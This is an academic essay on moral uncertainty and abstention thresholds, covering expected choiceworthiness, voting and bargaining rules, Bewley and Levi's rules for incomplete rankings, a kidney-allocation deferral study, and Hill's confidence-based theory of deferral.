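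These are real reasons to prefer one rule to another, but they don't establish how bad a mistake would be. MacAskill and colleagues say that equal variance is a way to reach a decision when theories are incomparable, and does not reveal how the theories compare. Their rule also chooses B once C is available, if we calculate the variance over the available options. They tentatively accept such reversals, because nobody could calculate the variance over every conceivable option. A threshold built on their rule can therefore shift when someone adds a hopeless option.

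A common scale creates a different problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) therefore rejects expected choiceworthiness as the foundation and proposes methods adapted from the study of social welfare. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a theory on which lying is always wrong may only rank actions, without assigning an infinite penalty to a lie. They would then use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how many others rank below and above it.

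### Voting, bargaining and the favourite theory

Some methods avoid the common scale. The simplest is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which means choosing A in the example. MacAskill and colleagues object that the answer depends on how finely we divide the theories. Under this rule, someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival view would kill one person to save ten. If that person then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent, the rival view has the highest credence and the killing is forbidden.

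We can repair this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories support it. But this rule still ignores the stakes, so it would accept a 49 per cent chance of a grave wrong to avoid a 51 per cent chance of a slight one.

A stricter rule requires a supermajority of the credence, say two-thirds, to favour an option. In the example, neither option has that much support, so the procedure abstains and the default outcome stands. This abstention threshold needs no common scale, but somebody has to choose the two-thirds, and the rule treats a slight preference and a grave objection alike.

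Ignoring the stakes can do damage over a series of decisions. Suppose three theories have equal credence and we face three yes-or-no choices. Each time, "yes" is better by 1 point on two of the theories and worse by 3 points on the third, and a different theory loses each time. "Yes" has two-thirds support in every round, but three "yes" answers gain 2 points and lose 3 on each theory, so three "no" answers would have been better on all of them. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the favourite theory can lead to such results, and that the problem also affects the favourite option, the Borda rule and equal variance.

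Bargaining could avoid some of these losses. Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, who trade support across issues and then vote. In the example, theory 1's delegates could concede B, losing 2 points, in return for gaining 5 on another issue where theory 2's delegates lose 3. Both sides gain overall on their own scales, so nobody has to compare the units.

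With ordinary voting, a bloc with 60 per cent of the votes would not need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the votes, though the option with the most votes always wins. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version based on proportional chances. The proposal is appealing when a procedure makes many decisions together. But for a single patient there may be nothing to trade, and the result depends on which other decisions are on the agenda.

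A person can also split the resources. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss giving each charity a share proportional to the credence in the theories that recommend it, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. This works for money, but not for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to perform an operation.

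### When different people hold the rival views

If the views belong to different people, designers must first decide what kind of solution they want. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) divides the proposals for AI systems into three kinds. In a moral solution, designers apply a theory or principle, largely regardless of who believes what. They may choose one they think is true, one that everybody accepts, or one that everybody would accept under idealised conditions. In a compromise solution, they look for a fair settlement, for instance through a vote. In an epistemic solution, they treat people's opinions as evidence of which moral view is true, and may then maximise expected choiceworthiness.

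Other disagreements are easier to classify. If two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, their beliefs are evidence about the answer. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, they need a compromise. Robinson argues that a moral disagreement could call for either approach, and that moral solutions, a third kind, are the weakest because they either disregard the dispute or stop working where people no longer agree.

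Robinson proposes choosing the method with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake together with the loss it would cause. For example, some people think the state must require seat belts because they save lives, while others think such a law violates freedom. A system could compromise on a small fine. But people may also disagree about whether to compromise, and then about how to settle that disagreement, so the designer has to start from some contestable choice.

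Moral risk is a helpful test when one method plainly rests on worse evidence, such as guessing people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases. It is less helpful when the evidence is equally good, because comparing the risks requires judging how bad each mistake would be, which is what the parties disagree about. Robinson accepts that the test does not generally favour any one kind of solution. Robinson also sets aside the option of keeping machines away from especially sensitive decisions, such as when to launch nuclear missiles, though this is another way to reduce moral risk.

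Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that voting and other forms of social aggregation still depend on moral choices, so they are not neutral. Somebody must decide who counts, how to weigh their opinions and which procedure to use.

Their main example is software that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and is also an important record of war. They give removal one good mark, for protecting children, and one bad mark, for suppressing history. Leaving the picture up gets two good marks, for public access and history, and one bad mark. A rule that requires two good marks allows only leaving the picture up. A rule that rejects any option with a bad mark allows neither, so the system must pick the lesser evil, ask a human or defer. The marks are the same under both rules, so whether the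 software abstains depends on the choice of aggregation rule.

A designer also cannot adopt every attractive rule. Baum and Slavkovik cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can at once respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank two options without depending on a third. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods can violate even unanimity, overruling a verdict shared by every theory, if designers also let the context adjust the credences.

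### The case for combining anyway

Defenders of combining values can reply that many decisions cannot be postponed. MacAskill and colleagues describe a government that knows what a carbon tax would do but does not know how to weigh future people against present ones. Philosophers will not settle that question soon, "but we still need to act now". The doctor faces a similar problem, since an infection may kill the patient while the moral argument continues.

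Refusing to combine rival values also has moral drawbacks. Someone who will not trade one view off against another has no reason to pick Susan's option B, and may risk an extreme wrong to avoid a slight one. Robinson adds that we would give up most of the expected benefits of AI systems if they never made decisions on which people morally disagree. There are also arguments for equal variance, so the choice of scale is not wholly arbitrary.

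This is a good defence of having some rule for combining values, but it is most convincing where abstaining is impossible, and then there is no threshold to set. Where a procedure could hand the case on, setting a threshold requires comparing how bad handing it on would be with how bad a mistake would be under each theory. Giving the theories equal say does not provide that comparison.

### Waiting for a better moral view

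Expected choiceworthiness does give the decision-maker one reason to wait, because they might learn something. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information the way economists calculate the value of a weather forecast. They take the expected choiceworthiness of the decision made with the information and subtract that of the decision made without it, so information that could not change the decision has no value.

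In one example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. A malaria charity would provide one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. For every $100, a campaign against battery cages would let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year. The head is 99 per cent sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value, but has a 1 per cent credence that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is then 38,000 healthy human years, so the money should go to the malaria charity.

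If the head could learn the truth first, there would be a 1 per cent chance of switching to the campaign and gaining the equivalent of 3.7 million years. The knowledge is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the charity's prices. Philosophical argument can't provide certainty, but if it reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent, the value falls to about $300,000. At 70 per cent, it is zero, because the malaria charity would still be ahead even if the argument favoured the hens.

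This calculation suggests deferring for as long as the expected gain from further thought exceeds the loss from delay, and then deciding, even if still unsure. The doctor might spend an hour with an ethics committee but not a month. Under this rule, low confidence alone is a poor reason to abstain, because a person can be very unsure and have no prospect of learning more.

The rule still needs a common scale. The $3.7 million figure assumes that a healthy human year has the same value on both views about hens. Suppose the head thought the two views had no common unit, and gave the gap between the grants equal weight on each. If that gap is worth 100,000 years, as it is on the first view, a 1 per cent chance of switching is worth 1,000 years, and the information is worth only $100,000. The rule also gives no reason to wait when two people are each certain of opposing views, unless one of them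 might change their mind.

### Should a case count as unresolved if its answer flips?

In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, a symposium paper on conflicts of value in AI systems, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose combining the values and then checking how stable the answer is. Their system maximises expected choiceworthiness among the options that its fixed rules permit. If a small change in the weights or credences reverses the answer, the system should call the values "incommensurable", report that the matter is indeterminate, and either offer a limited set of options or escalate the case. One of their examples is whether to give a patient a prognosis bluntly or gently.

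This is better than reporting a narrow winner as a firm result, and it is easy to do. But a flip shows only that the scores are close. Two nearly identical treatments may flip with every small change in the weights, though picking either would do no harm. A small improvement to either treatment would make it the better choice, which is not true of incomparable options.

The test also depends on the scale. Hughes and Nguyen say that lowering the credence in one theory from 0.9 to 0.7 can reverse the choice between two responses. That is true of the raw scores in the earlier table, where A beats B only when the credence in theory 1 is above about 0.83. But they provisionally suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the permitted options. With two theories and two options, the choice on that scale can change only at a credence of 0.5, so the same drop in credence would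 not reverse it.

A more serious problem is that the test can miss real disputes. If the clinic's patient has a 20 per cent chance of disease, a procedure that gives a missed disease a weight of 10 refers the patient, and would do the same at 9 or 11. The decision changes only when the weight falls below 5, so the test treats the case as settled. Yet someone who gives a missed disease a weight of 4 would send the patient home. To catch that disagreement, the test would have to vary the weights as widely as reasonable people do, and Hughes and Nguyen do not say how large a "small" change should be.

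## Can the range of disagreement set the threshold?

One possible rule is to vary the weights as widely as reasonable people do, decide a case only if every admissible weighting favours the same option, and otherwise abstain. A weighting is admissible if the procedure treats it as reasonable. The disputed range is the set of cases in which admissible weightings favour different options.

If we leave referral aside, the clinic chooses between treating and withholding treatment. Suppose a needless treatment has a loss of 2 and a missed disease has a loss of w. If p is the probability of disease, treating is better when wp exceeds 2(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 2/(2 + w). Someone who sets w at 10 would treat above a probability of 0.17, and someone who sets it at 4 would treat above 0.33. If everyone's w lies between 4 and 10, everyone agrees to withhold treatment below 0.17 and to treat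 above 0.33. The disputed range is between those two probabilities, and it includes the patient with a 20 per cent chance of disease.

These two thresholds come from the spread of opinion about the harms, so setting them doesn't require a numerical loss for abstaining, which Chow's rule would need. The weightings also don't need a common scale, because each one only has to rank the options. If one person doubled all their losses, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the disputed range.

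### Rankings with gaps

Economists arrived at this idea through an argument about whether one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had assumed we can compare people's welfare either fully or not at all. In a Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) defends partial comparisons with an example. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we cannot match up everyone's welfare unit by unit.

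For example, suppose the fire gave Nero 1,000 units of welfare and took 10 units from each of 500,000 other Romans. It did more good than harm only if a unit of Nero's welfare counts for more than 5,000 units of anyone else's. People who count it as 1, 10 or 100 units would all condemn the fire.

The more weightings we admit, the fewer outcomes we can rank. With just one, we can rank them all, but if we admit every possible weighting, we can say that one outcome is better than another only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Sen thinks that quite limited comparisons will often be enough for a social decision.

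The economist Truman Bewley applied the same idea to uncertainty about facts and added a rule for what to do when two options can't be ranked. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which first circulated in 1986, drops the usual assumption that a rational person can rank any two gambles. In Bewley's model, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Bewley also assumes "inertia", meaning that the person stays with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

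This explains why people who disagree so rarely bet against each other. Suppose one person puts a candidate's chance of winning between 40 and 60 per cent, and another puts it between 50 and 70 per cent. No odds would look favourable to both across their whole ranges, so they do not bet. On the standard theory, any difference between two people's probabilities should be enough for a bet.

Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. When neither the current plan nor a new one is better under every distribution, choosing the new one would be "equally rational". So the theory permits a procedure to abstain in the disputed range, but we need a further reason to think it should.

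The philosopher Isaac Levi took a different view of the same gaps in his book, also called *Hard Choices*. He argued that people often have to act before they have balanced their competing values, and that a rational act then need only be "admissible", not optimal. An option is admissible if it comes out best on at least one permissible combination of probabilities and values. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi said that the lack of a single number may reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that any exact figure would be arbitrary, rather than confusion.

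The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of probability functions to a committee whose members each hold one opinion. Bewley's decision-maker changes course only when every member agrees, while Levi's may choose any option that at least one member ranks first. For the patient with a 20 per cent chance of disease, Levi's rule allows either treating or withholding treatment, and Bewley's continues whatever was already being done.

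Levi's test shows a weakness in requiring unanimity. Suppose a patient can have surgery, have radiotherapy or wait. One weighting scores these options 10, 0 and 4, another scores them 0, 10 and 4, and the other admissible weightings are mixtures of those two. An equal mixture scores surgery and radiotherapy 5 each and waiting 4. Waiting is never the best option, but neither treatment beats it on every weighting. A procedure that treats waiting as the status quo and requires unanimity to depart from it will therefore wait, even though every admissible weighting ranks one of the treatments higher. A sensible amendment is to count the default outcome as an option and rule out abstaining when no admissible weighting ranks that outcome first.

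### A test on donated kidneys

A recent study of organ allocation comes close to applying the unanimity rule in practice, though to uncertain facts rather than disputed values. In the United States, nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. National rules set the order in which organ procurement organisations must offer each kidney to compatible patients. A kidney deteriorates while the offers go out, so an organisation that expects many refusals may offer it out of sequence to someone further down the list. That may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

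In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to advise on this choice. They used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, leaving out the years that COVID-19 disrupted most. For each kidney, their models estimate p, the probability that a patient will accept it within the first 100 offers. The records give some support for the cutoff of 100, since 58 per cent of the kidneys still unplaced at that point were eventually discarded, compared with 20 per cent of all kidneys.

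They give a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody accepts it early, and a cost of β to moving a kidney that somebody would have accepted early. The expected costs are then:

- keep in sequence: 1 − p
- move out of sequence: βp

The two are equal when 1 − p = βp, or p = 1/(1 + β). The kidney should stay in sequence if p is above that threshold and move if p is below it. The main results use β = 0.5, which makes risking a discard twice as bad as needlessly passing over the people at the front of the queue and puts the threshold at two-thirds.

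The models can only estimate p, so they use a 99 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate among similar kidneys. The model recommends keeping the kidney in sequence if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and moving it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval contains the threshold, the model abstains, because the uncertainty could change the answer. This is Bewley's rule with the interval in place of the set of distributions. As in the clinic example, the calculation includes no penalty for abstaining.

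Two models make these judgements. One is a decision tree, which puts each kidney into a single group according to features such as the donor's kidney function and biopsy results. The other is a set of 80 overlapping rules extracted from a larger model. When a kidney matches several rules, the rule set uses the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of their intervals, so it recommends an action only if every matching rule supports it. The combined system, called the Arbitrator, follows a recommendation if both models agree on it, or if one makes it and the other abstains. It defers the decision if both abstain or if they recommend opposite actions.

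The Arbitrator made a decision for 93.5 per cent of the 21,574 kidneys in the test set and deferred the other 6.5 per cent. Both models recommended the same action for 17,121 kidneys, and only one made a recommendation for another 3,060. Of the 1,393 deferred kidneys, neither model made a recommendation for 1,043, and the two made opposite recommendations for 350. The system would have moved 70 per cent of the better-quality kidneys that were discarded, though nobody knows how many of those would then have gone to a recipient. A more complex model, XGBoost, reviewed the deferred kidneys in place of human experts.

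XGBoost's average cost was 0.20 on the deferred kidneys and 0.22 on those for which only one of the simpler models had made a recommendation, so the deferred cases were not the hardest. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of the single-recommendation kidneys may be inherently less predictable, while the deferred ones may need only a better model. An interval can be narrow even when individual outcomes vary a great deal. If we know that 60 per cent of a certain kind of kidney find an early taker, moving such a kidney has the lower expected cost at β = 0.5, but the move will be unnecessary six times out of ten.

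The measure p may also not capture the right thing, since it reflects what surgeons accepted in the past. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the decisions with published medical research. It endorsed 62, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Six of those eight concern kidneys with signs of acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do well after a transplant. The researchers describe this audit as exploratory, and clinicians have not yet checked it.

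### From one weighting to a range

All these figures depend on β = 0.5. The researchers ran their models with seven values of β from 0.1 to 9 but used 0.5 for their main results. They leave eliciting β from people to future work. In each run, the system allows for uncertainty about p but treats β as known.

Suppose instead that reasonable people put β anywhere from 0.25 to 1, an illustrative range that does not come from the study. They then consider needlessly passing over the front of the queue at least a quarter as bad as risking a discard, and at most equally bad. The threshold, 1/(1 + β), ranges from 0.8 down to 0.5. Every weighting in this range favours keeping a kidney in sequence if p is above 0.8 and moving it if p is below 0.5. Under this rule, a model can decide only if its interval lies entirely above 0.8 or entirely below 0.5.

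Six intervals that Pollack and colleagues report for different kinds of kidney show the effect:

| Interval for p | β = 1 (threshold 0.5) | β = 0.5 (threshold 0.67) | β = 0.25 (threshold 0.8) | Any β from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032–0.067 | move | move | move | move |
| 0.486–0.710 | abstain | abstain | move | abstain |
| 0.499–0.663 | abstain | move | move | abstain |
| 0.682–0.764 | keep | keep | move | abstain |
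| 0.788–0.882 | keep | keep | abstain | abstain |
| 0.918–0.939 | keep | keep | keep | keep |

At β = 0.5, the model would decide for every interval except 0.486–0.710. With the range of weightings, it would decide only for the intervals in the top and bottom rows. Coverage across all the kidneys would therefore fall below 93.5 per cent, though Pollack and colleagues did not calculate coverage for a range of β.

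The abstentions in the last column have different causes. The interval 0.682–0.764, for a group of donors with good kidney function and little scarring, lies entirely between 0.5 and 0.8. Wherever the true rate falls within that interval, someone at β = 1 would keep the kidney and someone at β = 0.25 would move it. They disagree about values, so more data on kidneys will not end the dispute. The interval is based on 788 kidneys, and with four times as many it would be about half as wide but still inside the disputed range.

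The interval 0.788–0.882 is mostly above 0.8. If more data showed that the true rate was 0.83, everyone would agree to keep the kidney in sequence, so the abstention here is mainly due to uncertain facts. Only a sliver of the interval 0.499–0.663 lies below 0.5, so in practice it is a dispute about values too.

To separate the two causes, a procedure can check whether the admissible weightings agree at each value of p that the evidence leaves open. If they disagree at every value, no further evidence about p can produce agreement. If they agree at some values, more evidence may settle the case, and it is more likely to do so if those values make up most of the interval. A procedure that reports the result can send the 0.788–0.882 kidneys to a transplant specialist and the 0.682–0.764 kidneys to whoever has the authority to decide how much the queue matters.

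The check is possible only if the procedure records uncertainty about facts separately from disagreement about values. Levi's theory does this by using one set for probabilities and another for values, then testing each option against every pairing of the two, as Seidenfeld (2019) describes it in a memorial talk. A system that merged both into a single confidence score could not distinguish a kidney that is poorly studied from one that people disagree about because their values differ.

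### What if somebody holds an extreme view?

Under a unanimity rule, only the two most extreme weightings affect the thresholds. If 98 people put β between 0.4 and 0.6, one puts it at 0.25, and another puts it at 1, the disputed range runs from 0.5 to 0.8, the same as it would without the 98.

More extreme views leave more cases undecided. Someone who sees no value in respecting the queue sets β at 0, which puts the threshold at 1. They would move every kidney that had any chance of refusal, so the procedure could never decide to keep one. Someone who sets β at 100 would keep any kidney with more than a 1 per cent chance of early acceptance, which would stop the procedure from moving even the worst kidneys in the table. If both weightings are admissible, the procedure decides almost nothing. People who know how the rule works also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone whose real β is 1 can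 lower the bottom threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 by claiming that it is 9.

Less extreme disagreement does less damage. If every β from 0.1 to 9 is admitted, the thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.91, and the intervals 0.032–0.067 and 0.918–0.939 still produce decisions because they lie outside that range. Even a ninety-fold disagreement about values doesn't change the decision in the clearest cases, and the same would be true in the Nero example.

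One remedy is to require less than unanimity. Suppose a panel of ten gives these values for β: 0.05, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 9. All ten agree only if p is below 0.1 or above 0.95. If nine are enough, p need only be below 0.5 or above 0.8, because a single extreme member can no longer block a decision.

Economists have studied rules of this form. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a person with several "selves", each of which prefers one option to another only if all of its own probability distributions favor that option. The person prefers an option if at least one self does. The nine-out-of-ten rule has the same structure if we treat each possible group of nine panel members as a self. Such preferences need not be transitive, so with many options and several kinds of harm, the panel could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

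A supermajority rule also excludes a view because few people hold it, which is a poor test of whether the view is reasonable. The panel member who puts β at 9 may be the only one who has spent years on the waiting list. It would be better to exclude weightings because of their content, and clear cases can show which ones to exclude. If everyone agrees, after discussion, that a kidney with a 95 per cent chance of early acceptance should stay in sequence, they have ruled out any β below 1/19. If everyone agrees that a kidney with a 5 per cent chance should move, they have ruled out any β above 19. Sen's example works in the same way, since we need not accommodate a weighting that justifies Nero's fire.

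The panel uses agreed verdicts to choose the weightings and then uses the weightings to produce agreed verdicts, which can look circular. This objection is largely fair when a decision depends on a single probability. Saying that β lies between 0.25 and 1 is then just another way of saying that everyone would keep a kidney at 0.8 and move one at 0.5. The weightings become useful when the panel can apply them to cases it has not discussed, for instance when a new preservation method changes the chance that a kidney survives a long search. They are also useful when a decision involves several harms, because a few agreed comparisons can then settle many others.

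Under the unanimity rule, someone still has to decide who sits on the panel and which cases are clear enough to count. The contestable choice that Chow's rule left open therefore remains, but it is easier to make. People who cannot agree on one value of β may readily agree that 0.001 and 1,000 are absurd, and they can often agree on much narrower limits.

### Asking only the questions that matter

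Some of the range may reflect poor measurement rather than real disagreement. Few people have thought about how many needless moves are as bad as one discarded kidney, so their first answers will be rough. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two reasons for representing a person's opinion by a set of numbers. The person may have an exact opinion that we can describe only roughly, or may have no exact opinion. Levi was writing about probabilities, but the same distinction applies to values. Better questions can narrow the part of the range that comes from describing exact opinions roughly, but not the part that comes from indeterminate opinions or from real differences between people.

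Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study which questions to ask people to learn how bad different mistakes are. People are better at comparing outcomes than at putting numbers on them, but comparisons within a single case aren't enough. We may learn that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red light, and still not know whether a program that must misread either a stop sign or a postbox should misread the postbox. That requires a question about both cases at once. Bhatia and colleagues prove that with questions spanning k cases, the loss from not knowing the true severity of mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/k. But longer questions are harder to answer, and the answers may be less reliable.

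Most of the possible questions about β are unnecessary for setting a threshold. The kidneys with the interval 0.682–0.764 should stay in sequence if everyone's β is above about 0.47, and be moved if everyone's is below about 0.31. So the panel can be asked whether needlessly moving two kidneys is at least as bad as letting one risk being discarded. Anyone who says yes has a β of at least 0.5. If everyone says yes, the kidneys stay in sequence, and nobody needs to ask whether β is 0.6 or 0.9. If some say yes and others are sure that even four needless moves would be less bad than one risked discard, the dispute is real, and asking for exact values won't help. For the kidneys at 0.918–0.939, no question about β is worth asking.

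It also helps to show people what each weighting would lead to. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people affected by a decision system should see the achievable trade-offs before anyone sets the priorities. Its example uses German loan data, where a lender wants profit and a regulator wants fairness between social groups. People who expect a bitter argument over fairness may find that one version of it costs the lender very little. If fairness means doing the best for the worst-off group, the lender can achieve it and keep about 98 per cent of the maximum profit. If it means having no gap between groups, the lender keeps less than 75 per cent.

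In the kidney study, the panel could consider a pair of results instead of a value for β. At β = 0.5, XGBoost would move 67 per cent of the better-quality kidneys that nobody accepted early, and would needlessly move 14 per cent of those that somebody did. It is easier to say whether that trade-off is acceptable than whether β should be 0.5. People may choose weights to get a result they already wanted, but someone who revises their weighting after seeing its results may simply have a clearer idea of what they think.

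### Does the rule only postpone the weighing?

Spizzirri extends the worry about hidden weightings to methods that keep several values separate and list the unbeaten options. These methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it", Spizzirri writes, because a system that acts must still pick one option from the list, and asking a person about each decision is impractical at scale.

The objection does not apply outside the disputed range. When p is between 0.918 and 0.939, the procedure keeps the kidney in sequence without choosing any β between 0.25 and 1, and nobody has to choose one later. A list of unbeaten options would include both options whatever the value of p, because moving the kidney always does better on avoiding discards and keeping it always does better on respecting the queue. The limits on β rule one of them out. So the procedure relies on some weighing, but only on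 the part that people already agree about.

Spizzirri is right about the disputed range. Someone has to weigh the queue against the risk of discard, and the unanimity rule only identifies the cases in which they must. People can handle these cases if they are a few per cent of the total, but if they are half, the procedure does little more than sort cases for people to decide.

Instead of handing these cases on, a designer might add a cautious rule for them. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) examines a combined rule that follows the unanimity rule wherever that gives an answer, and elsewhere chooses the option whose worst expected result, across all the opinions in the set, is least bad. The paper applies this mainly to experts who differ about probabilities, where it is a reasonable way to be careful.

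The range of disagreement works badly as a guide when the weighting is disputed, because the answer depends on the unit in which we measure losses. Take a kidney with a 70 per cent chance of early acceptance. Suppose first that a risked discard counts as a loss of 1 and a needless move as a loss of β, where β lies between 0.25 and 1. Keeping the kidney in sequence then has an expected loss of 0.3 on every weighting, while moving it has an expected loss of 0.7β, which is 0.7 at worst, so the cautious choice is to keep it. Now suppose instead that a needless move counts as a loss of 1, so that a risked discard counts as 1/β, which lies between 1 and 4. Moving the kidney then has an expected loss of 0.7 on every weighting, while keeping it has an expected loss of up to 1.2, so the cautious choice is to move it. The range of weightings is the same in both cases, so whoever picks the unit decides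 what happens to the kidney. That makes the choice of unit a hidden weighting of the kind Spizzirri describes.

The unanimity rule gives the same answer in either unit, so leaving the case undecided is better than settling it by a method whose answer depends on the unit. But a kidney deteriorates while people deliberate. If nobody reviews it in time, it stays in sequence, which is the outcome preferred by the person who sets β at 1.

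## Should higher stakes demand more confidence in a value judgement?

A panel that follows the unanimity rule uses the same range of weightings for every decision, whether it is placing one kidney or rewriting the national rules. But most people want more certainty when more depends on the answer. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) builds this habit into a theory of when to defer, in which the more important a decision is, the more confidence someone needs in a value judgement before acting on it. Someone with too little confidence should defer, so the abstention threshold rises with the stakes.

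### A nest of rankings

People hold some preferences more firmly than others. Someone may be fairly confident that they would rather sacrifice one life than let a thousand people die, less confident if the sacrifice would save only ten, and less confident still if the ten were petty criminals. A single set of admissible rankings cannot represent these degrees, because the person counts as sure if all the rankings agree and as having no view otherwise.

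Hill replaces the single set with a series of nested sets. The smallest holds the rankings that the person finds most plausible, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. The larger the set whose rankings all share a preference, the more confident the person is in that preference.

Every decision also has an importance level. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns one of the sets to each level, and never assigns a smaller set to a more important decision. The person may choose an option only if every ranking in the assigned set places it at least as high as every alternative. If no option passes, no choice is permitted, which Hill takes to mean that the person should defer if possible.

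Take the doctor whose patient with dementia once signed a refusal of antibiotics. Suppose the doctor can give tablets at home, provide comfort care only, or send the patient to hospital for a drip, and considers three rankings:

| Ranking | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most plausible) | tablets | comfort care | drip |
| 2 | tablets | drip | comfort care |
| 3 (least plausible) | comfort care | tablets | drip |

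The first ranking gives most weight to the patient's present enjoyment of life and dislike of hospitals, the second to survival, and the third to the signed refusal.

If the infection is mild, the decision has low importance and only the first ranking counts, so the doctor gives tablets. If the decision has medium importance, the second ranking counts too. The two rankings disagree about second place, but both put tablets first, so the doctor still gives tablets. If the infection is likely to kill the patient, the third ranking also counts. It puts comfort care above tablets, so no option is best on all three rankings, and the doctor defers.

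The doctor can be confident in one comparison and unsure of another. All three rankings put tablets above the drip, so if those were the only options, the doctor would choose tablets at every level of importance. If the only options were comfort care and the drip, the doctor would choose comfort care at low importance but defer at middle importance, where the first two rankings differ.

The theory affects numerical thresholds in the same way. In the clinic described earlier, treating is better when the probability of disease exceeds 2/(2 + w), where w is the loss from a missed disease. Suppose the clinic admits more values of w as the decision becomes more important:

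| Importance | Admitted values of w | Withhold below | Treat above |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| middle | 5 to 8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| high | 4 to 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

At low or middle importance, the clinic would treat a patient with a 30 per cent chance of disease, but at high importance it would defer.

### Why should the stakes matter?

Raising every loss in proportion leaves Chow's thresholds unchanged, but raising the losses from errors while the loss from deferring stays fixed widens the range of probabilities that lead to deferral. If the clinic's two harms rise from 2 and 10 to 20 and 100 while the loss from a referral stays at 1, the range widens from 0.1–0.5 to 0.01–0.95. This may explain much of the ordinary intuition about stakes, since an hour of a specialist's time is a small loss when a life depends on it. Hill needs the stronger claim that stakes matter even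 when the loss from deferring rises in proportion.

The 2012 paper leaves a full defence of that claim to other work. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) defends the corresponding claim about factual beliefs by arguing that tools should suit the task. A medium-sized hammer can break up a bookcase, but demolishing a building takes a wrecking ball. It is likewise pedantic to demand great confidence for a trivial choice, while staking many lives on an avoidable hunch is irresponsible.

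Hill also compares two patients who each have, by the doctor's best estimate, a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support the estimate for the first patient, but the evidence for the second is contradictory. Standard decision theory recommends the same treatment for both, but it seems reasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second.

The comparison with tools is a good reason to look for better judgement before a grave decision, but it is less helpful when none is available. A builder who has only a hammer must either use it or leave a dangerous wall standing, and higher stakes alone don't determine which is better.

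### Being unsure and being less well informed

*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic reasons to defer. An extrinsic reason depends on something beyond the decision-maker's present view of the options, such as what a specialist knows or what the decision-maker may learn by next week. The value of moral information is an extrinsic reason. An intrinsic reason depends only on how unsure the decision-maker is now. For example, a judge may allow an appeal in a very difficult case without expecting the higher court to do any better.

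These reasons lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone would pay an expert to decide whether to take a bet with $1 million at stake. If they would pay because the expert knows more, they should also pay something, though much less, for a decision on the same bet with $10 at stake. If they would pay because they lack confidence, they may pay nothing for the $10 decision, since it requires less confidence.

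Hill suggests that intrinsic reasons help explain why people pay active fund managers, whose results seem too poor to justify their fees, and consult horoscopes before hard decisions. But these examples make intrinsic deferral look like a weakness, since someone who takes a hard choice to an astrologer learns nothing and doesn't improve the outcome. Being unsure may explain why people defer, but to justify deferring we need some reason to think that the recipient will decide at least as well or has a better right to decide.

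### When deferring has a price

Under the 2012 rule, someone who lacks the required confidence defers whenever they can, whatever it costs. The 2015 model adds a price, but it covers only people who are unsure of the facts. The nested sets now contain probability distributions instead of rankings, and the smallest contains just one, the person's best estimate. The person then decides as follows:

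1. If some option is best on every distribution in the set that the decision calls for, choose it.
2. If there is no such option, defer if the cost of deciding is greater than the cost of deferring.
3. Otherwise, choose the option that is best on the best estimate.

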